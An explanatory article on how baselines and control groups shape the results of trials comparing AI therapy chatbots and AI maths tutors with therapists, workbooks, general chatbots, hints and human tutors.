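Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between any of the groups. Shoshani told HCPLive that trauma may need specialised treatment and clinical judgment, and that the result shows where human care remains essential. The trial doesn't support the claim about human care, because the psychologists did no better than Kai or the waitlist. Without the waitlist, readers could have mistaken the result for evidence that Kai treats trauma as well as psychologists do. Because all three groups had similar results, the trial can't show whether neither treatment works for these symptoms or whether it was unable to detect a benefit. The team recruited students for general distress, so they may have had few trauma symptoms to improve, and the four-question version of the trauma questionnaire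 may have been too crude to detect a change.

### Twenty students to a psychologist

The therapy groups met once a week for 90 minutes, with 20 students per group according to the ISRCTN entry, so an equal share of the time was four and a half minutes per student. Kai's users spent an average of 83 minutes a week with it, spread over three days, according to ReachMD, and did not have to share that time. The two treatments therefore took similar amounts of a student's week, but students in group therapy mostly listened to other people. The E10 guideline warns that it is unfair to compare a new treatment with an effective one given at too low a dose, and this looks like such a comparison.

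Shoshani gives a different reason. She told HCPLive that anxiety often strikes late at night or just before an exam, when a weekly group can't help. She added that the trial took place during a long period of stress and uncertainty in Israel, when some students may have needed more individual and continuous support. "I would not frame this as AI being 'better than therapy'," she said. Her explanation is plausible and fits the group size, since a student in a group of 20 gets neither individual nor continuous support. But the trial can't separate the effect of constant availability from that of private attention or of what Kai wrote. A human counsellor who answered text messages at midnight might have done as well or better.

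Kai also had human support. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a team available around the clock, which the system alerts when it detects acute distress or risk. The trial therefore didn't test what a service would get by buying only the software.

Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the platform, although the trial's ISRCTN entry describes it as self-funded. The team submitted that entry in May 2025, after the 1 April start date given in the published abstract. The entry also lists substance use among the main outcomes, but the abstract doesn't. The gap of two points remains, but an independent team should repeat the trial before a university closes its therapy groups.

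Dolan also reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. This saves therapists' time if the students had recovered, but if they hadn't, Kai may be keeping them from the human care that Shoshani wants it to lead to.

The ISRCTN entry includes a second experiment, a much harder test that will compare Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service and, again, with a waitlist.

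### AI and therapists writing the same kind of feedback

A Swedish trial removed most of the differences in format. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that 263 adults with social anxiety took part, most of them in a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Four of the six groups got weekly written feedback on their homework, from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these people the truth about who was writing and deliberately misled the other half. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was a waitlist.

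Deceiving participants about who wrote the feedback separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of their beliefs about its author. About three in four participants had expected a human to help them more, but neither the real author nor the supposed one measurably affected symptoms or how people felt about the relationship. Many people who had a human therapist guessed that it was AI. Some who had AI wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

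Average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with feedback from a therapist. If the six groups were about equal in size, some 88 people received each kind of feedback. Assuming a standard deviation of 12 for illustration, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 5.5 points worse with AI to 1.5 points better. The ISRCTN registration, *PSY-CHAI*, describes this as a non-inferiority trial, but the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI feedback is equivalent, and they plan a larger study to test whether it is.

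The group without feedback matters most for interpreting the tie between the AI and the therapists. People in the other groups had a full self-help course as well as feedback, so the course alone could explain why they improved equally. In Japan, Sekizawa and colleagues found that automatic feedback kept more people doing their exercises but did not improve their depression. If the Swedish participants did just as well with no feedback, then neither the AI's feedback nor the therapists' made a difference. Stockholm University's announcement gives no scores for the group without feedback.

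A licensed psychologist also read every AI reply before it went out. None needed changing, which is encouraging, but a clinic that kept this check would save only the time spent writing replies, not the time spent reading them. Per Carlbring, who led the study, said it had not shown that AI can replace psychologists. He envisions a system in which psychologists approve replies drafted by AI.

### Limbic's trial measured the quality of a session

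Limbic, a British company, makes what it calls a cognitive layer, software that sits between a patient and a general-purpose language model. It reads the patient's messages for emotions and safety concerns, then checks and revises the model's draft reply. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested it with 227 participants in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Each participant had a live session with a plain language model, the same model plus the layer, or a licensed therapist.

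Afterwards, 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of how competently a therapist delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, without knowing who or what had conducted the session. Models with the layer scored 43% higher than plain models and also beat the human therapists. According to Limbic, clinicians rated 74.3% of the AI sessions higher than the top 10% of human ones.

The comparison with plain models is the more convincing of the two. The same four language models ran with and without the layer, so the difference comes from the layer, and it appeared with every model. This is useful evidence of how a specialised therapy system and a plain language model behave in a session for a company choosing between them.

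The comparison with therapists depends heavily on who they were and how they worked. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* and Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists* both report that there were only six therapists, who conducted their sessions by text. If about a third of the participants saw a human, the "top 10%" amounts to seven or eight sessions. In a text chat, a therapist who normally talks to people loses tone of voice and facial expression and has to type every reply, while a language model always works in text. The trial shows that Limbic's system produced better transcripts than six therapists working by text.

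A high rating on a competence scale doesn't show that patients recovered. Raters give credit for things like a clear structure and guided questioning, which a company can design software to supply in every session. Patients may benefit from that, or they may benefit more from a therapist who drops the agenda when something important comes up. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* covers a system with a similar design, in which a second model steers the chatbot through the phases of a session. The chatbot managed the basics but struggled to adapt to individual needs.

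The participants were less impressed with the AI than the clinicians were, and rated it about equal to the therapists. Limbic calls this "parity" because the scores were statistically indistinguishable. As with the invented trial of 30 people per group, a result described that way could still hide a difference.

Rollwage and colleagues have data on recovery, but from outside the randomised trial. They analysed conversations from 8,920 users of a Limbic app, and 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, against 33% of those with less. Nobody assigned these people to high or low exposure. The layer becomes more active in structured therapeutic sessions, so people who continued with such sessions got more of it, and they may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some of them were also seeing human therapists in the National Health Service, so the comparison can't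 show whether the app works better than a therapist.

### What to specify about the humans

These trials all compare AI with "therapists", but the word covers very different jobs:

| | Kai | Stockholm | Limbic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Psychologists, each with 20 students at a time | 13 therapists | Six licensed therapists |
| Channel | In a room, against a messaging app | Written feedback on both sides | Text chat on both sides |
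| Length | 12 weekly sessions | Nine weeks | One session |
| Main result | Symptoms | Symptoms | Clinicians' ratings |
| Untreated group | Yes | Yes | No |

AI researchers who test models on exams and other benchmarks have a similar problem with the human scores they use for comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took the test, how the developers recruited them, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human comparison should explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgment.

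Few benchmark reports say how long people had to answer. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. A person given ten seconds per picture would score very differently from a person given ten minutes, so the human scores in the other 48 reports are hard to interpret.

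In a trial of therapy, the number of professionals matters as well as the number of patients. The 331 students in Kai's therapy arm would have formed about 17 groups. Students in a group have the same psychologist and the same companions, so one dull psychologist can worsen the results of 20 people. Limbic's human average is even less reliable because it comes from only six therapists. The professionals' training also needs to be described in more detail than "licensed", which covers both a new graduate and someone with 30 years of practice.

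Caseload and time affect the quality of a professional's work. A therapist who writes feedback for a handful of trial patients can take care over each reply, while one with a full clinic may send three lines at the end of the day. The AI would look better against the second therapist, who would be the more realistic comparison for many clinics. Researchers should therefore report how many patients each professional had and how many minutes each patient got. Comparisons with human tutors and customer service agents need the same details.

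The most important detail is whether the system would replace these professionals. For a university that offers its students nothing, the relevant figure is Kai's lead over the waitlist. If the university already runs groups of 20, the relevant figure is the lead over group therapy, and the sensible response might be to make the groups smaller. For a clinic that runs a scripted chatbot, none of these trials tests whether a generative model would do better. Kai comes with daily check-ins, journaling tools and short guided exercises, which a script can also deliver, and a script with those features might have beaten the same therapy groups.

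## What does a comparison with a general chatbot or a workbook show?

Someone who can't get a therapist can still open ChatGPT or download a self-help workbook, at little or no cost. There is little reason to pay for a specialised therapy chatbot unless it does better than these at something that matters. One trial has compared such a chatbot with ChatGPT, and another has compared one with a workbook. The specialised chatbot did not clearly reduce symptoms more in either trial.

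### ChatMind against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatMind, a generative app built around solution-focused brief therapy, in which people name a problem and work out a small step towards solving it. For three weeks, 44 people were supposed to have three sessions a week with ChatMind, and 60 were supposed to have three conversations a week with ChatGPT. A third group of 43 only filled in questionnaires. Everyone got access to ChatMind at the end, so the third group was in effect on a waitlist.

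The table gives the leads in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean that the first-named option did better.

| Outcome | ChatMind over waitlist | ChatGPT over waitlist | ChatMind over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression (a second scale) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
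| Anxiety | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

On the PHQ-9, ChatMind beat the waitlist by 2.67 points and ChatGPT beat it by 2.47. If those estimates are right, a free general chatbot provides more than nine tenths of the specialised one's benefit over a waitlist. John Torous had asked whether ChatGPT would have helped Therabot's users as much as Therabot did. For ChatMind, the best guess is that ChatGPT helps about as much. That doesn't answer his question about Therabot, which its developers trained on therapy dialogues.

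The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it for at least ten minutes at a time, as if it were a therapy chatbot, about whatever was bothering them, which isn't quite how most people use it. That instruction gave participants a reason to talk regularly about a problem, which is part of what a specialised app offers. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from that, whichever chatbot people use. Participants' hope of improving could also have produced the benefit, since the only group that either chatbot outperformed was a waitlist.

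A second chatbot makes a useful control because it also offers conversation and attention. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a generative well-being app at several institutions, reports that some of the app's effects may have come from general engagement, such as a feeling of being supported, and not from its content. A comparison group using ChatGPT would have let the researchers check this.

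### What so small a trial can't settle

The difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT could be almost as large as either one's advantage over the waitlist, and it could favor either one. Kuta and colleagues based their sample size on a trial of human therapists that found a very large effect, 1.24 standard deviations, which 16 people per group would have been enough to detect. Two chatbots are unlikely to differ by that much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need about 390 people per group.

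Many participants also didn't follow the trial's instructions. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers tracked the sessions people started in ChatMind but relied on weekly confirmations from ChatGPT users. More than a third of each group didn't complete the final questionnaire. When Kuta and colleagues looked only at people who had followed the instructions, ChatGPT did slightly better on depression. This reversal is weak evidence for ChatGPT, because people who finish a course differ from those who give up, but it shows that ChatMind's small lead is weak evidence too.

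ChatMind's users had to enter a promo code to get started, which may have put some of them off. That inconvenience is part of the product for a service choosing between the two apps, but it could make it harder for a researcher to tell whether the therapy structure helps. The trial didn't track how long people spent talking to either chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatMind achieved the same result in less time.

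The specialised design may also have safety benefits that this trial was unlikely to detect. ChatMind looks for references to self-harm and directs users to helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. The trial recorded no safety incidents, but it excluded people in psychiatric treatment and followed 104 chatbot users for three weeks. Testing a safeguard against rare emergencies would require a far larger trial.

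### The Limbic Care app against a workbook

Limbic, whose software improved the sessions of plain language models in the trial described earlier, also makes the app Limbic Care. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either the app or a PDF workbook for six weeks. None was seeing a therapist.

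The app and the workbook contained the same lessons and exercises on worry, low mood or sleep. The workbook presented them as pages with blank boxes to fill in, while the app presented them as a conversation. The app also offered open-ended chat and "guided sessions", in which it asked about a problem and then recommended an exercise. The researchers paid people to fill in the weekly surveys but not to use either product.

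| | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened in six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes of use in the sixth week | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in anxiety score (scale of 0 to 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression score (scale of 0 to 27) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long, but their symptoms improved no more than those of the workbook group. Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but this doesn't show that the workbook was better, because its users started about a point higher and had more room to improve.

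This null result is much more informative than the one between ChatMind and ChatGPT. The team designed the trial to detect a 0.8-point difference in anxiety. Multiplying its estimates of the weekly difference by six gives a 95% interval for anxiety from about 0.75 points worse with the app to 0.4 points better. For depression, the interval is from 0.3 points worse to 0.9 points better. In an additional analysis, the results were about six times as likely if the groups didn't differ as if they did. The app may have a small advantage, but a large one is very unlikely.

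It is less clear whether either product worked, because there was no untreated group. The average workbook user spent 16 minutes on it in six weeks, which is very unlikely to have reduced anxiety by three points. The team had also admitted people because their scores were high, so some regression to the mean was inevitable. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both groups improved by more than people on waitlists usually do but, as with Ash, figures from other trials are a poor substitute for a waitlist group in the same trial.

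The app also tracked people's progress and gave them a to-do list, which the workbook didn't, so the language model may not have caused all the extra use.

### Why more use is not more benefit

*AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024), Limbic's summary of the trial on its website, begins by calling the app "2.4 times more engaging" than workbooks. It then describes the app as equally safe and effective. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the app was better overall.

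Developers like to measure engagement because software records it automatically and it responds quickly to product changes. It also has some relevance to health, since people can't benefit from a treatment they never open. But time spent partly reflects how slowly a product delivers its content. A page that takes one minute to read may take four minutes to work through in conversation. If two groups improve equally, the one that spent 61 minutes benefited less per minute than the one that spent 16.

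The team originally planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, which would have been closer to what matters. It switched to minutes because it couldn't track which pages of the PDF people had viewed. It also couldn't track use on paper, and about 10% of the workbook group had printed their copies.

People who use a mental health app more tend to improve more. Hull and colleagues found this among users of Ash, and McFadyen and colleagues found it with both the app and the workbook. They took it as a sign that the materials had helped. As with the 8,920 users of a Limbic app described earlier, though, motivation could be the real cause, or people may stop doing the exercises when they feel worse.

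The trial itself is a better test of whether extra time causes extra improvement. People randomly assigned to the app spent nearly four times as long with the materials as those assigned to the workbook, and because assignment was random, the two groups should have been similarly motivated. The app group still didn't improve more. The Japanese feedback trial produced the same pattern. Time may still matter if a minute with a workbook does more good than a minute with the app, but that would be little reason to buy the app.

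McFadyen and colleagues accept that engagement with an unsupervised app may not directly reduce symptoms. They suggest that users needed guidance towards the most useful features, and point to the guided sessions. App users who did more of these improved more on anxiety, but they chose to do them, so motivation could again be the cause. When the team compared guided-session users with people who had made a reasonable effort with the workbook, anxiety, depression and sleep improved at similar rates. Only a measure of everyday functioning favoured the guided sessions. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and propose giving a random subset of users access to the feature, which would show whether the sessions themselves cause the improvement.

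They also argue that engagement is valuable in itself for people waiting to see a therapist, because it could keep them in touch with the service and give software a chance to spot a crisis. This is plausible, but a trial can measure these outcomes directly by counting how many patients turn up for their first appointment or how many crises staff catch in time. Until someone does that, the extra 45 minutes show little more than that people were willing to use the app.

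### How a weak opponent flatters a new system

Another problem with the workbook is that Limbic's staff wrote it. Writing it themselves let them match its content to the app's, and they modelled it on materials from Britain's National Health Service. Still, people who build a new system rarely have much incentive to make the baseline as good as possible, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the comparison. A PDF is a very weak baseline for engagement, but the workbook clearly wasn't a weak one for symptoms, where it did about as well as the app.

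The best evidence on how often this distorts results comes from a distant field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Engineers already have standard methods for this, but researchers hope a trained model can produce an adequate answer faster. Of 82 papers that compared speeds, 76 reported that the new method was faster. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

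A fair comparison between a model and a standard method has to meet two conditions. First, the two must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because standard methods can trade accuracy for speed. Many papers instead timed a rough answer from the model against a very precise one from the standard method. Second, the standard method must be an efficient one for the problem, and some papers used one far slower than the best available.

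McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the original, and in seven it beat the machine learning method. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the proportion may be different across the whole field. But papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines had inflated the gains in other papers.

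Nobody has done a comparable audit of therapy chatbots, and the 79% can't be carried over to them. But researchers testing these chatbots could make the same mistakes, such as comparing a new system with an old language model. The ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial mostly used GPT-4o, in the winter of 2024–25. If a developer tested a new app against that model now, a win could come entirely from two years of progress in language models. Someone choosing between the app and today's ChatGPT would learn very little from it.

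Using the same model on both sides removes that problem, but the prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, can still differ. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google, 2026) shows how much these instructions can matter. The study analysed conversations in which 802 American adults each used one of several chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The chatbots all ran on the same model in the same app and differed only in their prompts. The control's prompt consisted mostly of instructions to answer health questions, stay on topic, avoid giving medical advice and keep a summary. The other prompts also included instructions to ask about the visit, explain what to expect and help choose questions for the doctor.

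In surveys after the conversations, users reported feeling prepared in 73.8% of responses from the structured groups, compared with 57.0% from the control group. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations. A prompt alone produced a gap of about 17 percentage points on both measures. A company that tested its own product with a polished prompt against a rival model with two lines of instructions could get a similar gap and attribute it to its own technology.

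Tan and colleagues chose the plain prompt to approximate what people get when they don't give a chatbot any special instructions. That makes it a reasonable baseline for the average user, but a poor one for a hospital that could write a page of instructions for a general chatbot itself. Their result also favours specialised design, unlike Kuta's. Preparing for an appointment, like setting a goal in the experiment by Schimpf and colleagues, has steps that a chatbot can check off, whereas a conversation about whatever is bothering someone mostly doesn't. However, Tan and colleagues measured how prepared people felt, so we don't yet know whether their appointments went better.

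A scripted baseline can be weak because nobody has maintained it. Suppose a university's old chatbot sends 30% of students to the wrong exercise because its keyword list is five years out of date, and a generative replacement sends 10% to the wrong one. The improvement is 20 percentage points. If a week spent updating the list would have cut the script's errors to 15%, only 5 of those points require a language model. A university that will never spend that week can fairly count all 20 points as a gain, but it should know that updating the list was a cheaper option.

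*Bloom* (2025), a study of an app that encourages physical activity, used a control app that had no language model but was meant to resemble a strong product from before such models existed. Its users answered the same reflective questions, planned their week from a menu and got notifications on the same schedule, written from templates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, so that the effects of a better layout aren't attributed to the model.

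### When people in the control group use chatbots too

The baseline can also get stronger during a trial because some people in a "no treatment" group will describe their problems to a chatbot. Tan and colleagues cite a poll in which one in four American adults used AI tools for health advice.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, lists control participants' easy access to the treatment among the problems specific to trials of language models. The control group in a drug trial usually can't get the experimental drug for free, but people in the control group of a chatbot trial can get something very similar in a minute.

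The effect on the results is easy to calculate if we assume that any chatbot helps its users equally:

measured lead = (share of treatment group using a chatbot − share of control group using one) × benefit of using one

This example uses the 3-point lead over a waitlist from the invented trial at the start, with its standard deviation of 6. The last column shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

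| Treatment group using a chatbot | Control group using one | Measured lead | Standardised | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.00 points | 0.50 | 60 |
| 100% | 25% | 2.25 points | 0.38 | 110 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.50 points | 0.25 | 250 |
| 60% | 25% | 1.05 points | 0.18 | 510 |

The chatbot is equally helpful in every row. In the last row, where many people in the treatment group also neglect the app, the measured difference between groups is about a third of the true benefit. A trial planned for 60 people per group would probably fail to detect a difference that small, and readers would conclude that chatbots don't help.

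If the researchers know what share of each group used a chatbot, they can correct for the dilution by dividing 1.05 by 0.35 (60% minus 25%), which gives 3 points again. This works only if the chatbots the controls use are as good as the one being tested and assignment affects people only through their use of a chatbot. The second condition could fail if being assigned the chatbot gives people hope, and that hope itself improves their outcomes.

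Removing the controls who used a chatbot is a worse solution. McFadyen and colleagues excluded the nine of their 218 controls who had been exposed to both the app and the workbook, which can hardly have changed the result. But if a quarter of a control group had used chatbots, perhaps because they were the most distressed, excluding them would leave a healthier control group and undo the random assignment.

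Measuring such use takes care. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a trial of doctors who wrote management plans with or without AI, recorded chat transcripts and also asked the doctors what they had used. Its researchers compared plans written with and without AI, but warned that the comparison couldn't show cause and effect, because a doctor's skill and the case's difficulty may influence whether the doctor asks for help.

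Asking participants what they have used can also give misleading results. *Intervention to Increase Condom Use Among Users of Sexually Transmitted Infection (STI) Self-Sampling Websites (Wrapped)* tested a non-AI website, and 43.3% of the control group appeared to have seen it. The researchers found little sign that people in the control group had actually accessed the site. They attributed the figure to their question, which asked whether people recognised images from the site. "Have you used AI?" could mislead in the same way, because some people will count a search engine's summary and others won't count ChatGPT as treatment.

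### When to keep chatbots out of the control group

To learn what a language model does for people, compared with having none, researchers need a control group without access to one. To create one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had participants work in a laboratory, on laptops and phones that the study supplied, in four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks. Firewalls blocked the control group from using all known language model tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

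That isn't practical for a therapy trial in which people live at home. Kuta and colleagues instead told their waitlist group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. Some people may have ignored this. Those who obeyed may have given up a way of helping themselves, which is one suspected reason why people on waitlists do worse. If so, the instruction would make both chatbots look more useful than they are to people who are free to use other chatbots.

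A student counselling service considering a therapy app does not need a control group without chatbots, because its students already have them. It should let the controls do as they like and record what they do. If half of them talk to ChatGPT and the app's advantage shrinks to 1.5 points, that is the correct estimate of what buying the app would add for those students, though it doesn't measure what chatbots do for people with depression. The estimate will also date quickly, so another university reading the result two years later would need to know how many controls had used a chatbot, and which one, before it could guess whether its own students would gain as much.

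## How has the baseline shaped findings about AI tutors?

Trials of AI tutors use much the same baselines as trials of therapy chatbots. Researchers compare the tutor with the scripted material it would replace, human tutors, ordinary lessons or studying without AI. One advantage is that they can test what students know instead of asking how they feel. But they also have to decide when to give the test and whether students can use the AI during it, and a tutor that clearly beats a baseline on one test may not beat it on another.

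### LearnLM against hints and human tutors

Hundreds of British secondary schools use Eedi, an online maths platform built on multiple-choice questions. Each wrong answer corresponds to a common misconception, and a pupil who picks one sees a pre-written hint about it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google and Eedi compared these hints with live tutoring by text chat. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

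In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to keep getting hints and 74 to get tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group got the opening question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor would work alone or with LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model further trained for teaching. When LearnLM was used, it drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the pupil saw it.

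| Success after a mistake | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human check | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

On the second try, human tutors beat hints by about 26 percentage points. On the next topic their lead was less than 5 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 9.7, so there may have been no difference. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing a question should get it right, but that is weak evidence that they can answer a different one. In the middle row, pupils had up to three more chances, so most of them succeeded whatever help they got, which limited how large the gaps could be.

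LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM really was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but not strong evidence. Its 10.1-point lead over hints (interval 4.6 to 15.4) is more convincing.

However, the comparison with hints has a problem that the comparison with human tutors doesn't. Pupils could cancel a tutoring session before it began, and the researchers counted those who did under hints, because they got a hint instead. This moved impatient pupils from the tutoring results into the hint results, which probably made tutoring look better. Pupils didn't know whether a human or LearnLM was about to help them, so cancellations can't have favoured one over the other.

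The intervals for hints also look too narrow. The interval for the next topic, 54.2% to 58.2%, is about what you would get if each of the 2,385 mistakes came from a different pupil. But the mistakes came from at most 165 pupils, and one pupil's answers tend to resemble each other, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance.

Assigning sessions instead of pupils made the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors efficient, since the same pupils experienced both. But a pupil who learned something from LearnLM on Monday still knew it when a human tutor helped on Tuesday, so the trial can't show whether a term with LearnLM would work better than a term with human tutors.

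### Why a supervised model isn't a model alone

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They found no harmful messages and only five factual errors, which suggests that the model could be trusted with the maths. They changed the other drafts most often because of pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood, and tutors cut this short because pupils were losing patience.

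Without a supervisor, some of those pupils might have stopped replying, and the 93% and 66% could have been lower, or about the same if the edits mattered less than the tutors thought. The trial had no group that used LearnLM unsupervised, so it compared tutors who had a model drafting their messages with tutors who didn't.

A school that buys the supervised version still has to pay qualified teachers. It saves money only if each teacher can handle more pupils at once. Most of the 17 tutors said the ability to do this was LearnLM's most useful feature, but they switched between supervising and tutoring within the same lesson, so the researchers couldn't measure how many pupils each tutor could handle in either role.

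### The hints belonged to a product that had beaten other software

A weak baseline can make a new system look better than it is, so it matters that Eedi's platform had done well in its own trial. In 2023–24, 2,901 pupils aged 11 and 12 at 20 schools either used Eedi or carried on as usual. According to Eedi, which commissioned the trial from an outside research organisation, pupils who used the platform finished the year 0.17 standard deviations ahead in maths.

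"As usual" mostly meant other software, because 89% of the control teachers used platforms such as Sparx or MathsWatch. Eedi's *How to raise attainment in mathematics* reasonably argues that this makes the result more robust than a comparison with no software. The lead might well have been larger against pupils who used none.

Eedi also reports an effect of 0.34 for pupils who completed about one quiz a week. That seems to be the overall effect divided by the share of pupils who reached this target (0.17 ÷ 0.49 = 0.35). Researchers can use the same correction when only part of a treatment group uses a chatbot. It assumes that pupils below the target gained nothing, so 0.34 is too high if they gained even a little.

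A two-year trial of Eedi's older product (2023–2025) found a lead of 0.30 standard deviations at the end. Eedi notes that the trial didn't include its AI tutor, so the older product could produce gains without one.

These results are for the whole platform, including its questions and the reports teachers used to plan lessons, so they don't show that the hints themselves work. Everyone in the LearnLM trial used the platform, so both groups got its general benefits, and tutoring only had to outperform the hints. Still, the hints were part of a maintained and fairly successful product, which makes the trial a better test than a comparison with a neglected one.

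### When a language model writes the script

A language model can also write hints in advance. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that students learned about as much from a model's hints as from human tutors' hints. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that a human had to check and approve each of the model's hints. So a developer could use a model to write a script cheaply and have staff check it once, without ever sending students the model's live replies. A generative tutor has to do better than that option to justify the risk of sending replies that no one has checked.

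In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) ran almost exactly this comparison. They gave 400 American adults three practice problems on writing equations for fences, such as one with a gate. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also saw a standard explanation that Gemini had written beforehand. A third got that explanation plus a few sentences from Gemini about their own mistake. The fourth discussed each mistake with a Gemini tutor, which asked guiding questions and withheld the answer as long as it could.

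Explaining people's own mistakes to them didn't measurably help. On harder versions of the practice problems, the tutor's group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. This difference only just reached significance (P = .048), and the researchers had predicted no benefit.

The tutor's advantage didn't extend to other problems. Everyone had started by getting a question about a fence with a missing side wrong, and one test question required the same skill. Average scores on that skill rose from 15% to 64%, by about the same amount in every group. A company that tested only its tutor, before and after, could have claimed a gain of nearly 50 points, although people who only saw the right answers improved about as much. Some of that rise would also be regression to the mean.

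People with the tutor spent 13.3 minutes practising, compared with about 7 in the other groups. Even so, they found the session less frustrating. But another six minutes of practice problems might have helped the explanation groups just as much, so although the tutor was better per problem, the experiment doesn't show whether it was better per minute.

### Older tutoring software is still missing as a baseline

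Long before language models, researchers built intelligent tutoring systems, programs that estimate what a student knows, choose suitable problems and give prepared hints at each step. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that some of these systems taught about as well as human tutors. The systems' main drawback was that they took a lot of work to write, because developers had to anticipate students' mistakes one by one.

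In ordinary schools, maths software has had more modest effects. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts them at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. It gives similar averages for intelligent tutoring systems and about 0.3 for human tutoring. In NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, a trial with 10,369 English primary pupils, those assigned to the tutoring program Maths-Whizz made one month more progress than those who weren't.

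Full intelligent tutoring systems are the natural baseline for generative tutors, but no trial seems to have randomly assigned students to one or the other yet. *TutorGym* (2025) said that far too few studies had seriously compared the two, and that researchers had instead tested language models against human-written hints and classroom teaching. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) compared them directly and found that even the best model came only slightly close to matching how the older systems adapt to a student. But this was a benchmark without students, and the models it tested are now well over a year old.

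The closest study to such a trial is an experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used a maths platform called NUMI during one lesson in March 2026. All of them got videos, practice questions, feedback and worked solutions, and a random half also got an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Without the AI tutor, the platform is scripted, but it doesn't follow each step of a student's reasoning as the most elaborate older systems do.

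The researchers also required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while letting others move on more freely. They thought students who couldn't skip ahead would have more reason to use the tutor properly.

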